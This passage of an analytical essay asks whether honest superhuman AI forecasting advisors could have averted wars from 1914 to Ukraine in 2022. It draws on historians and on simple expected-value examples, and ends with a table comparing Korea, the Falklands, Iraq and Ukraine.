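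Some scholars treat this fear as the main cause of the war. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany's leaders brought on the war because they expected Russia to overtake them. Russia had a program to enlarge its army by 1917. A correct forecast of that growth could have strengthened the case for war, unless the advisor also pointed out that revolution had nearly toppled the Russian government in 1905 and could do so again.

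Other historians put more weight on blunders. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across several governments and portrays leaders who failed to see the horror they were about to cause. On this view, good advisors would have had many errors to correct.

The two views are compatible, because German leaders may have risked a European war out of fear while also misjudging how bearable it would be. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had foreseen four years of terrible fighting, they might well have held back. The German, Austrian and Russian emperors might still have bluffed or tried for a limited war, but they would have preferred concessions to a general one. All three monarchies had fallen by the end of 1918, an outcome that even a German government certain of decline would have had little reason to choose.

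A superhuman advisor could probably have seen that a long war was likely. In 1898 Ivan Bloch, a banker from Russian Poland, argued that modern firearms would drive armies into trenches and turn a great war into a ruinous stalemate. Lord Kitchener, who became Britain's war minister in August 1914, expected the war to last at least three years. An advisor could have tested such views against the trench fighting in the Russo-Japanese War. The advisor couldn't have been certain, since the German army came close to Paris in the first weeks. But even a 50% chance of a four-year war should have alarmed governments that were planning for a war of a few months.

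If Germany alone had had such an advisor, the war would have become much less likely, because Austria-Hungary needed German support to risk fighting Russia. If Russia alone had had one, it would have had a strong reason to abandon Serbia, so any peace would have come at Serbia's expense. A British advisor might have led the cabinet to warn Germany earlier and more clearly, or it might have persuaded the cabinet to stay out and leave France and Russia to fight.

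With advisors in every capital, each government would have known that a general war would be ruinous and that its rivals knew this too. That would have encouraged concessions, but it would also have tempted each side to stand firm and wait for the others to give way. If all the governments had known that the war would last four years, they would probably not have started it in August 1914. It is much less clear that correcting any smaller error would have prevented the war, or that peace would have survived Russia's growth over the next few years.

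The British view of Germany is harder to judge. In 1907 two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, argued about whether Germany was trying to dominate Europe, and Jervis says we still can't be sure who was right. Even if Germany had no such aim, he thinks that its power and restlessness made it a menace and that Britain could not safely let it win another European war. If historians can't settle the question with the archives open, an advisor in 1914 might not have settled it. But the advisor wouldn't have needed to know Germany's ultimate aims to predict what Germany would do that summer.

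### 1939: why a true picture of Hitler favored war

Hitler rearmed Germany, sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland, annexed Austria and dismantled Czechoslovakia before his invasion of Poland in September 1939 led Britain and France to go to war with him. Jervis thinks leaders misjudged one another's intentions even more badly than in 1914. The supporters of appeasement misread Hitler completely, and their opponents failed to see that only a war would stop him. Hitler doubted that Britain would fight.

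A true picture of Hitler would have shown that he wanted more than Britain and France could ever accept. Jervis concludes that both sides preferred fighting to the concessions that peace would have required, so there was no bargaining range. Only the timing of the war was left to decide, and because Germany was getting stronger, better understanding would have started the war earlier, when Britain and France might have won fairly quickly and easily.

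A better forecast from an advisor might have led to a short war in 1936 or 1938, which might have saved tens of millions of lives. The advisor would still look harmful if one only counted wars.

A prime minister would have found a preventive war against Hitler's Germany hard to defend. He could never have shown the public what the war had prevented, and many people would have seen it as an attack on a country that was only recovering its own territory. Jervis notes that the postwar world might also have been difficult to manage if other people, including the Germans, still saw Hitler more favorably. Even if an AI advisor had persuaded the cabinet to fight, the cabinet might still have lacked the public support it needed.

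The British also greatly overestimated the power of bombing, which gave them a reason to avoid war. They thought the German economy was weaker than it was, and their faith in economic pressure was a reason to think they could wait. Correcting either error would have strengthened the case for acting early.

On August 25, 1939, Hitler called off an invasion of Poland planned for the next morning, after Britain signed an alliance with Poland and Italy declined to join him, but he attacked a week later. This suggests that better information about British resolve would have delayed him only briefly, although he may still have hoped that Britain was bluffing.

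Jervis says that almost the only portrait of Hitler as deterrable comes from the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who saw him as an opportunist whom Western leaders misled by giving way. If Taylor was right, an honest German advisor might have kept the peace in 1939 by convincing Hitler that Britain would fight. It could not have done this in 1938, when the British government was looking for a way to avoid fighting.

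Hitler's next mistake looks more foolish in hindsight than it was. In the spring of 1940 he expected Britain to make peace, and Jervis points out that while France was falling, the British cabinet spent two days debating whether to open talks with Germany. A superhuman advisor might also have told Hitler that a settlement was a substantial possibility, and that forecast would not have been bad just because Churchill won the argument.

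An advisor in London or Paris alone would therefore probably have led to an earlier war on better terms for Britain and France. One in Berlin alone might have helped Hitler choose a better moment or divide his enemies. With advisors on both sides, Hitler would have known early that Britain and France understood his aims and were ready to fight. He might have backed down while Germany was weak, but his enemies' advisors would have warned that he was only waiting. Accurate perception almost certainly wouldn't have produced a lasting peace with Hitler, but it is much harder to say when the war would have started or how it would have gone.

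### 1941: Japan's forecasts of defeat

By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years. In July it moved troops into southern Indochina, and the United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, which in practice stopped American oil exports to Japan. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, estimates that this cut off 80% of the oil Japan needed. Japan had enough in storage for about two years of peace or a year and a half of war. The United States wanted Japan to leave both Indochina and China before trade resumed.

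Japan's leaders had warnings. 牧野's *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論* describes how the army recruited economists to study a possible war with Britain and the United States. Their group, the Akimaru Agency, was supposed to find the enemy's weakest point and work out how long Japan's economy could last. Hiromi Arisawa, one of its leading members, was available because his university had suspended him after the police arrested a group of left-wing professors.

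A second body, the Total War Research Institute, answered to the prime minister. In April 1941, it brought together promising young officials from across the government, who formed a mock cabinet and used confidential information from their ministries. This account comes from MANTANWEB's *Ryuhei Matsuda plays Emperor Showa in NHK drama*, an article about a television drama based on the officials' work.

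Their war game survives in *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War No. 1*, which identifies countries by letter. Japan invades a southern territory, evidently the Dutch East Indies, in November 1941. The next month, the cabinet splits over whether to attack country A, evidently the United States. The premier urges caution, but the high command insists and the war begins. Early in 1942, air raids on Tokyo burn down some 32,000 houses. By summer, Japan has won a major naval battle, but A's attacks are growing fiercer and ministers doubt the economy can supply what the high command wants. The players foresaw how Japan's government would decide on war as well as how the war might go.

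According to Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), the institute concluded that Japan would win early victories but run short of oil, shipping and raw materials, and would probably lose within several years unless the United States chose to negotiate. This is a personal blog that gives no sources, but a 2025 statement from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan also says that both the institute and the Akimaru Agency predicted inevitable defeat.

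The navy's commander, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, agreed. About two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, he predicted a long war that would exhaust Japan's resources, and Record quotes his conclusion: "We must not start a war with so little chance of success."

### Why they fought anyway

HistoryNet quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that, by the usual standard of consistent calculation, the Japanese leaders' decision to go to war "appears to have been rational." The alternatives to war were economic ruin or giving up China. Jervis, who draws on Sagan, adds that Japan's leaders equated losing China with losing their national survival. Gloomy forecasts therefore did not stop them from going to war.

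According to Friar Musings, the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, compared war to an operation on a dying patient with a 30% chance of success. He thought that by the end of 1942 Japan would have no chance. Suppose Japan's leaders valued keeping the empire at 100, giving up China peacefully at 20 and losing a war at 10. With a 30% chance of success, war would be worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37, which is more than 20, so they would fight. They would do the same at any chance above about 11%, so an advisor that lowered the estimate from 30% to 15% would not have changed their decision.

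Suppose the advisor had also convinced Japan's leaders that defeat would mean millions of deaths, burned cities and foreign occupation, so that they valued defeat at −100. War would then have been worth −40, and they would have needed a 60% chance of success to prefer it. A forecast that Japan would probably lose may have mattered less than a vivid and believable description of defeat. Yamamoto had tried to give one in 1940, when he said Tokyo would burn to the ground three times.

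*Planning for War* (2020) questions whether the leaders were calculating in this way, and argues that the army's best-trained officers knew Japan couldn't win. The American economy was almost five times as large as Japan's in the late 1930s. The essay considers several reasons why they fought anyway, including resentment of Western power, belief in the superior spirit of Japanese soldiers and perhaps a desire for promotion. It also stresses that in 1936 young officers murdered Finance Minister Korekiyo Takahashi, who had repeatedly warned that Japan would lose such a war. An AI advisor would have been harder to silence, but officers could still have killed a minister who repeated its forecasts.

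There is also evidence that Prime Minister Hideki Tojo expected to win. The Japan Times (2018) describes a memo in which he appears relieved, tipsy and sure of victory the night before the attack. But he had already made the decision by then, which may have shaped his estimate, so the memo is weak evidence of how confident he was in September. His predecessor, Fumimaro Konoe, told people on the day of the attack that he expected a miserable defeat for Japan, according to 朝日新聞GLOBE＋'s *日米開戦（真珠湾攻撃）の日、近衛文麿は「悲惨な敗北」予期 終戦工作の末A級戦犯* (2021).

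### Which Japanese and American errors mattered

Japan's leaders knew that they would probably lose a long war, so they hoped for a shorter or more limited one. On November 15, they approved a plan for ending the war, which Hata's *Comparative Analysis of Japan and U.S. Global Strategy 1941-43* compares with its American counterpart. The plan relied on Germany and Italy to help defeat Britain, and assumed that the United States would then lose the will to keep fighting. But the German advance on Moscow was already failing, and the Soviet army counterattacked two days before Pearl Harbor. An advisor that tracked German losses and winter supplies could have detected how weak this part of the plan was.

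The shipping estimates mattered too. In October the navy minister and the head of the planning board wanted to avoid war, but they changed their minds after an optimistic forecast that shipbuilding would rise and that losses would fall after the second year. American submarines later cut Japan off from much of the oil and other resources it had gone to war to obtain. An AI advisor would have been good at this kind of calculation, and an honest estimate might have kept the two men opposed to war. They might still have given way under pressure from the military, as the ministers in the war game did.

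American officials made a different mistake. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, thought no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. The attack did prove disastrous for Japan, but Acheson was wrong to infer that it wouldn't happen. Record argues that this belief blinded Washington to the embargo's likely effects, and the embargo provoked Japan instead of restraining it. An American advisor that understood how Japan's leaders saw their choices could have told President Roosevelt to ease the embargo or expect a war.

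Advisors would probably have helped most in July 1941, before either side had committed itself. Most Japanese leaders expected only a limited American response to the move into southern Indochina, and the freeze of Japanese assets surprised them. American officials expected economic pressure to make Japan more careful. If each government had correctly predicted the other's next step, Japan might have stayed out of southern Indochina, or the United States might have kept some oil flowing.

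How much this would have achieved depends on why the two countries fought. *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (2024) attributes Japan's entry into the war to a self-reinforcing cycle of Japanese aggression and Western sanctions. If that is right, preventing one step could have prevented those that followed. Jervis thinks the rising hostility mostly revealed an existing conflict. In his view, Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan do so. If he is right, the two advisors would have confirmed that no lasting deal was possible.

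But even a temporary deal might have been valuable. In November, Japan's foreign minister prepared a fallback offer to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for an end to the embargo. Both governments would have found the offer more attractive if they had foreseen the war that would follow a refusal. With oil arriving again, Japan would have had less reason to attack at once, and within months Germany's failure in Russia would have made an attack look much less promising.

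An advisor in Tokyo alone might not have prevented the war, since Japanese experts had already made the most important forecast it could have offered. It would have had to change the leaders' minds about Germany, shipping or the consequences of defeat. An advisor in Washington alone might have led the United States to ease the embargo or to prepare its forces better for an attack. Advisors on both sides would have had a reasonable chance of delaying the war but a smaller chance of preventing it, because neither could have made Japan willing to leave China or the United States willing to let it stay.

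## Wars blamed on miscalculation: Korea, the Falklands, Iraq and Ukraine

Britain and Hitler's Germany probably had aims that no deal could reconcile, and the same may be true of the United States and Japan. Four later wars look more preventable. In each, at least one government soon turned out to be badly wrong about its rival. But the mistakes had different causes, and advisors could have corrected some much more easily than others.

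### Korea, 1950: a warning before the decision

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. American-led United Nations forces landed behind the invaders at Inchon on September 15 and soon forced them to retreat. On September 27, President Truman authorized General Douglas MacArthur to pursue them across the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. Truman's aim had grown from rescuing the South to unifying the country. China, which borders North Korea along the Yalu River, warned him not to send troops across the parallel.

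Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, traces these warnings through American archives. In early September, the US consul general in Hong Kong reported that China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had said China would fight outside its own territory if UN forces approached the Yalu. Later that month, China's chief of staff said China would resist American provocations. Washington had no reliable way of talking to Beijing, so on the night of October 2 Zhou sent his most direct warning through the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar.

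The warning became more specific on its way to Washington. In the Chinese text of the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou says that if American troops cross the parallel, China can't stand by and will *guan*, a vague verb for taking charge of something. In *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, Webb (1950) relayed the warning to American embassies as a threat to send troops if American forces crossed, but not if only South Koreans did. The channel was also slow. When Panikkar told Zhou that the Americans might cross within 12 hours and that India would need 18 to act on his message, Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

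American officials doubted the threat for several reasons. The CIA thought India was biased against the United States, and many diplomats distrusted Panikkar. Most officials also believed that Moscow controlled China's foreign policy, and Moscow was plainly holding back. They expected China to weigh the military odds as they did. China had barely any air force and had just fought a long civil war. The best time to intervene had been the summer, when UN forces held only a corner of the peninsula. Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought it would be "sheer madness" for China to enter the war.

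They also assumed that China knew the United States meant it no harm, despite evidence that it didn't. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, sent on September 29, Kirk (1950) relayed a report from Panikkar that China's leaders were convinced the Americans wanted to carry the war into China and restore Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader who had fled to Taiwan. Jervis finds the case striking because neither side realized how differently the other saw the situation.

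Some officials took the danger of Chinese intervention seriously. Ovodenko notes that five National Security Council papers from July and August went from hardly mentioning it to calling it a strong possibility. On October 3, the State Department's China office wrote that Zhou's threat could not safely be treated as a bluff. The same day, another official, U. Alexis Johnson, suggested sending only South Korean troops north. An advisor that weighed these reports together would probably have agreed with the worried minority.

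But no advisor could have been certain, because China had not made up its mind. At about the time Zhou was warning Panikkar, Mao Zedong told Stalin that China would hold its troops back for now because they were poorly equipped and might lose, but that he had not made a final decision. The Soviet ambassador, who forwarded the message, admitted that he didn't understand the change of position (Roshchin (1950), in *Ciphered Telegram from Roshchin in Beijing to Filippov [Stalin]*).

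Mao then changed course several times. On October 8, he told Stalin that he had appointed a commander and that Chinese volunteers could cross by October 15 (Mao, 1950, *Telegram from Mao Zedong to Filippov (Stalin)*). According to *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (Kim, 2018), Zhou agreed with Stalin on October 11 not to send troops, Mao confirmed this the next day, and an emergency meeting of the Chinese leadership reversed the decision on October 13. When the CIA told Truman on October 12 that it saw no convincing sign that China intended a full-scale intervention, its estimate was close to the truth.

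An accurate estimate of the odds might still have changed Truman's decision. On October 15, MacArthur assured him that at most 60,000 Chinese could cross the Yalu and that UN forces would slaughter them. If Truman had known there was even a 30% chance that a much larger army would come, he would have had a strong reason to stop short of the border or adopt Johnson's suggestion.

### Why China hid its army

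China made its threat harder to believe. According to Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010), China moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea, while MacArthur's command estimated in late November that it faced about 70,000. The Chinese marched over mountain roads at night and hid during the day. If a unit had to move in daylight, every man had to freeze when a plane appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who didn't. American officials also noticed that Beijing had not prepared for air raids or mobilized its economy, and took this as a sign that China was bluffing.

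Schelling found the secrecy puzzling, because a conspicuous Chinese force might have persuaded the UN command to stop. Slantchev argues that China hid its troops because an army that shows itself can be attacked before it is ready. Suppose B can mass its troops openly or in secret. If A sees them and stops, B gets a settlement worth 0.5. If A sees them and attacks anyway, A comes prepared, and war is worth only 0.1 to B. If B hides its troops, A is sure to advance, but surprise makes the war worth 0.4 to B. B does better by showing its troops only if the chance that A would stop is above 75%.

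A state that looks weak may therefore be strong, and the lack of visible preparations in China was poor evidence that it was bluffing. Superhuman advisors would also change B's choice. If B expected A's advisor to find the troops anyway, B would gain nothing by hiding them and might as well display them in the hope that A would stop.

Kim believes that China also made a serious mistake, by expecting the UN forces to halt at the narrow part of the peninsula, between Pyongyang and Wonsan, once Chinese troops entered. China would then have secured the far north without fighting. But on October 9, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told MacArthur to keep fighting even if the Chinese came in, as long as he had a reasonable chance of success. Kim's account is hard to reconcile with China's secrecy, since troops can't persuade an enemy to halt if the enemy doesn't know they are there. If Kim is right,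 each government wrongly expected the other to hold back.

A halt at that line could have suited both sides. The United States would have gained Pyongyang and removed most of the threat to the South, and China would have kept a buffer, which the British Foreign Office had guessed in September it would want. It's less clear that China would have been satisfied. Kim shows that Mao was eager to send troops in August, before any American had crossed the parallel. But North Korea held almost the whole peninsula then, and China's leaders hoped their troops could finish the war quickly. In October, Mao hesitated even as the danger came closer. Two good advisors would have had a fair chance of preventing the war between China and the United States, although the Korean War itself had already begun.

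### The Falklands, 1982: resolve that the landing helped to create

On April 2, 1982, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that it had long claimed. Britain sent a naval task force about 8,000 miles and retook the islands by June 14. About 900 people died. Argentina's military rulers, led by General Leopoldo Galtieri, had not expected Britain to fight, and the British government had not expected an invasion.

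The Argentine view had some basis. The official British inquiry, the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), usually called the Franks Report, records that British ministers acknowledged in 1966 that Argentina could easily take the islands. The next year, Britain told Argentina that it was prepared to give up sovereignty under conditions that included respect for the islanders' wishes. In 1981, Britain announced that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, the navy's ice patrol ship in the area. MercoPress (2022) quotes the committee's conclusion that some British policies "may have served to cast doubt on British commitment" to the islands.

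British ministers had not decided before the landing that they would fight, so it is unclear whether anyone could have predicted it. The head of the navy, Henry Leach, persuaded Margaret Thatcher only on March 31 that he could assemble a task force within days. Officials had treated the islands as a costly nuisance, but the landing was a national humiliation and made them matter far more to Britain. A forecaster that only projected Britain's earlier behavior would have predicted another compromise.

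A better advisor would have asked how Parliament would react to the armed seizure of British subjects. In December 1980, members of all parties had attacked a proposal to transfer sovereignty and lease the islands back. An advisor could reasonably have expected them to be angrier about an invasion, and concluded that a prime minister who accepted one might lose office. Galtieri could not have been certain from this that Britain would fight, but a rough probability was enough for his decision. Suppose he valued holding the islands at 1, the status quo at 0, and a defeat that would bring down his government at −3. Invading would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a British reconquest was below 25%, and an honest estimate would probably have been higher. Galtieri lost power within days of the Argentine surrender.

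The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow blames motivated bias on both sides. In his account, the junta faced a failing economy and public unrest and needed a success, so it persuaded itself that Britain would give way. British leaders had no attractive policy either. Thatcher said in the Commons debate on the report that Argentina was interested only in sovereignty, while any solution had to be acceptable to the islanders (the Margaret Thatcher Foundation has published the debate). Defending the islands properly would have been expensive, so it was comforting to think that talks could continue indefinitely.

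The Franks committee blamed the British government less than Lebow did. It found that ministers could not have had earlier warning because the junta made its decision so late (quoted in Hansard, 1983). A speaker in the debate objected that this finding covered only an invasion on April 2, and not whether Britain could have foreseen one at another time (Margaret Thatcher Foundation). The objection is a good one, because an advisor could have told Thatcher in February that the risk for the year was high and rising, even though no advisor could have given the date before the junta chose it. She could then have sent a submarine south and told Argentina about it. Telling Argentina would have mattered because a force can't deter a government that doesn't know about it, and Britain had kept secret the small force it sent in 1977.

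If only Argentina had had an excellent advisor, it might have waited for planned cuts to shrink the British navy. Another speaker in the debate denied that waiting would have helped Argentina, because other carriers would have been available and Britain had already reprieved two assault ships (Margaret Thatcher Foundation). With advisors on both sides, Britain would also have seen a reason to keep those ships. The two governments would probably have avoided war in 1982, but they still would not have reached an agreement, since neither advisor could have made the islanders want to join Argentina.

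### Iraq, 2003: doubt that looked like guilt

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. It had none of these weapons. In 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the search for them after the invasion, reported that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. He also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to rebuild such weapons once international sanctions ended, mainly because he feared Iran.

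According to Duelfer, Saddam didn't want Iran to know how weak Iraq was. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who studied captured Iraqi records and interviewed former officials for the US military, found that Saddam told senior colleagues Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt in public because that might encourage Israel to attack. He was trying to send different messages to different audiences, but the United States received the message he meant for his neighbors.

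The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes that Saddam kept up the doubt about Iraq's weapons as a deliberate policy. She argues that Iraq was trapped by its earlier lies, because every admission about an old program showed that it had cheated and suggested there was more to find. Iraq's leaders also struggled to make frightened subordinates cooperate with inspectors. If she is right, Saddam was often trying, and failing, to convince others that Iraq had disarmed.

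Honest behavior by Iraq could look like deception. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played the UN Security Council an intercepted conversation in which an Iraqi officer ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Powell presented this as concealment. Woods and colleagues think the order was part of a late effort to comply by removing traces of weapons that no longer existed. The words fit either explanation, so a superhuman advisor should have treated them as weak evidence.

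Saddam also overestimated how much his enemy knew. In *The Achilles Trap* (2024), the journalist Steve Coll reports that Saddam assumed the CIA knew he had no weapons of mass destruction. He therefore took American accusations as an excuse to remove him and saw less point in disproving them. Powerful AI could make this mistake more common, because a state that expects its rival's AI advisor to know everything may not bother to explain itself.

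American agencies had few good sources inside Iraq, and they treated Iraq's failure to account for old weapons as evidence that it still had them. They also discounted government experts who thought some aluminum tubes Iraq had bought were for rockets, not enriching uranium. In a later study of the failure, Jervis concluded that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion. If an advisor had lowered the estimated chance that Iraq had such weapons from 90% to 60%, the government might still have gone to war. In the earlier example of secret missiles, A had reason to attack at just over 20%.

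That example comes from Debs and Monteiro, who see the invasion of Iraq as a preventive war of this kind, rational even though there turned out to be nothing to prevent. Duelfer's findings partly support this, since Saddam could not have made a believable promise never to rearm. The United States had a similar problem. Its official policy since 1998 had been to remove him, so he had little reason to think that disarming would make him safe.

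But this commitment problem depended on mistakes. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March they reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear program. Even if Saddam had restarted the program that spring, a bomb would have been years away, so waiting a few more months carried little risk. American leaders also greatly underestimated how hard it would be to occupy Iraq. By the political scientist Robert Powell's rule, a harder war makes sense only if it prevents a larger shift in power. An accurate forecast of the occupation would have weakened the case for war even if everyone had remained unsure about the weapons.

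Saddam needed advice at least as badly, because he expected France and Russia to restrain the United States, doubted that American troops would march on Baghdad, and had officials who were often too afraid to correct him. An advisor could have convinced him that an invasion was likely and that he therefore had more to fear from Washington than from Tehran. If he had then opened everything to inspectors, and an American advisor had recommended giving them more time, the war would probably not have started in March 2003. Lasting peace would have needed years of inspections and an American government willing to leave him in power.

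### Ukraine, 2022: right about the attack, wrong about the war

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, later reported that Russia had planned to overcome the country in ten days and be ready to annex it by August. Instead, Ukraine held Kyiv, and within six weeks Russian troops had withdrawn from the north. Western governments sent Ukraine weapons and froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves. Russia's foreign minister said nobody had predicted the freeze.

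Before Russia invaded Ukraine, polling for its security service had shown many Ukrainians ready to resist, The Washington Post reported in August 2022. But the officials responsible for Ukraine had spent years cultivating agents there who told them what they wanted to hear. President Vladimir Putin planned the war with a very small group, and even many Russian commanders learned of it only shortly before it began. The secrecy helped the army surprise Ukraine near Kyiv, but it also excluded people who might have noticed flaws in the plan. As with the Iran war, an AI advisor could have looked for such flaws without risking a leak.

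The strength of Western support was harder to predict. Western governments had responded mildly when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and they decided much of their 2022 policy after seeing that Ukraine could survive. If Kyiv had fallen in three days, there might have been no Ukrainian government to arm. A good forecast of Western support therefore depended on predicting how well Ukraine would resist.

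Western analysts made a different mix of errors. American and British intelligence correctly warned that Russia would invade, but many officials and experts expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had counted Russia's modern weapons and given too little weight to its poor logistics and Ukraine's will to fight. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, said afterward that French intelligence had expected conquering Ukraine to have a "monstrous" cost and had thought Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost but wrongly inferred that Putin saw it too, the same kind of mistake Acheson had made about China.

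An accurate advisor would almost certainly have told Putin that his plan would fail, but he might still have chosen a smaller war. Suppose Moscow valued control of Ukraine at 100, the prewar situation at 40 and a failed war at 0. If it gave its plan a 70% chance of success, an attack was worth 70 and looked better than peace. If an advisor lowered that chance to 10%, marching on Kyiv would be worth only 10. But suppose the advisor also found that a war for the east and south alone had a 75% chance of success, and that Moscow valued this smaller prize at 60. That war would be worth 45, still more than peace, so Russia would attack.

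Russia's later behavior gives some support to this darker possibility. After the attack on Kyiv failed, Putin concentrated on the east, and in September 2022 he called up 300,000 reservists. He no longer believed in a ten-day war, but he kept fighting. However, by then a retreat would have meant admitting a disastrous mistake, whereas in January, before the invasion, he could have sent the troops home and called the deployment an exercise. He might therefore have decided against invading if he had expected a long war.

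The advisor would also have had to assess what would happen if Russia waited. Putin saw Ukraine moving toward the West and its army growing stronger. An advisor that confirmed this would have strengthened the case for a preventive war. It might also have predicted that invading would speed up both changes and could bring new members into NATO, as it did with Finland and Sweden.

Advisors on the other side would have made a better Russian plan less likely to work. If Western governments had known how well Ukraine would fight, they would have had more reason to arm it before the invasion. In the example, lowering the smaller war's chance of success below two-thirds makes peace the better choice for Moscow. But a large and visible delivery of weapons might have led Russia to attack before they arrived. Good advisors on both sides would probably have prevented the attempt to seize Kyiv quickly,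 but it is much less certain that they would have prevented a war.

### The four wars compared

The table describes what was likely if leaders had believed their advisors.

| War | Main errors | Causes | Could analysis alone have fixed them? | Likely result with good advisors on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Washington expected China to stay out, and China may have expected the UN advance to halt | Faulty inference, hidden troops and a Chinese decision that kept changing | Mostly, since good odds could have justified stopping | A fair chance of a halt short of the Yalu and no war between China and the United States |
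| Falklands, 1982 | Argentina expected Britain not to fight, and Britain expected no invasion | Motivated bias on both sides and decisions that came late | Largely, though not the date of the invasion | No landing that April, but no settlement either |
| Iraq, 2003 | Washington was sure that Iraq had banned weapons and expected an easy occupation, while Saddam doubted that Americans would march on Baghdad | Missing evidence, past deception and officials afraid to speak | Only partly, because inspectors had to supply facts and neither side trusted the other's promises | Longer inspections instead of war that March, with some risk of war later |
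| Ukraine, 2022 | Moscow expected a quick collapse and weak Western support, while many Western analysts overrated Russia's army | Motivated bias, bad reporting and Western decisions not yet made | Most of the military errors, but not Russia's aims | No dash for Kyiv, but possibly a smaller and better-planned war |
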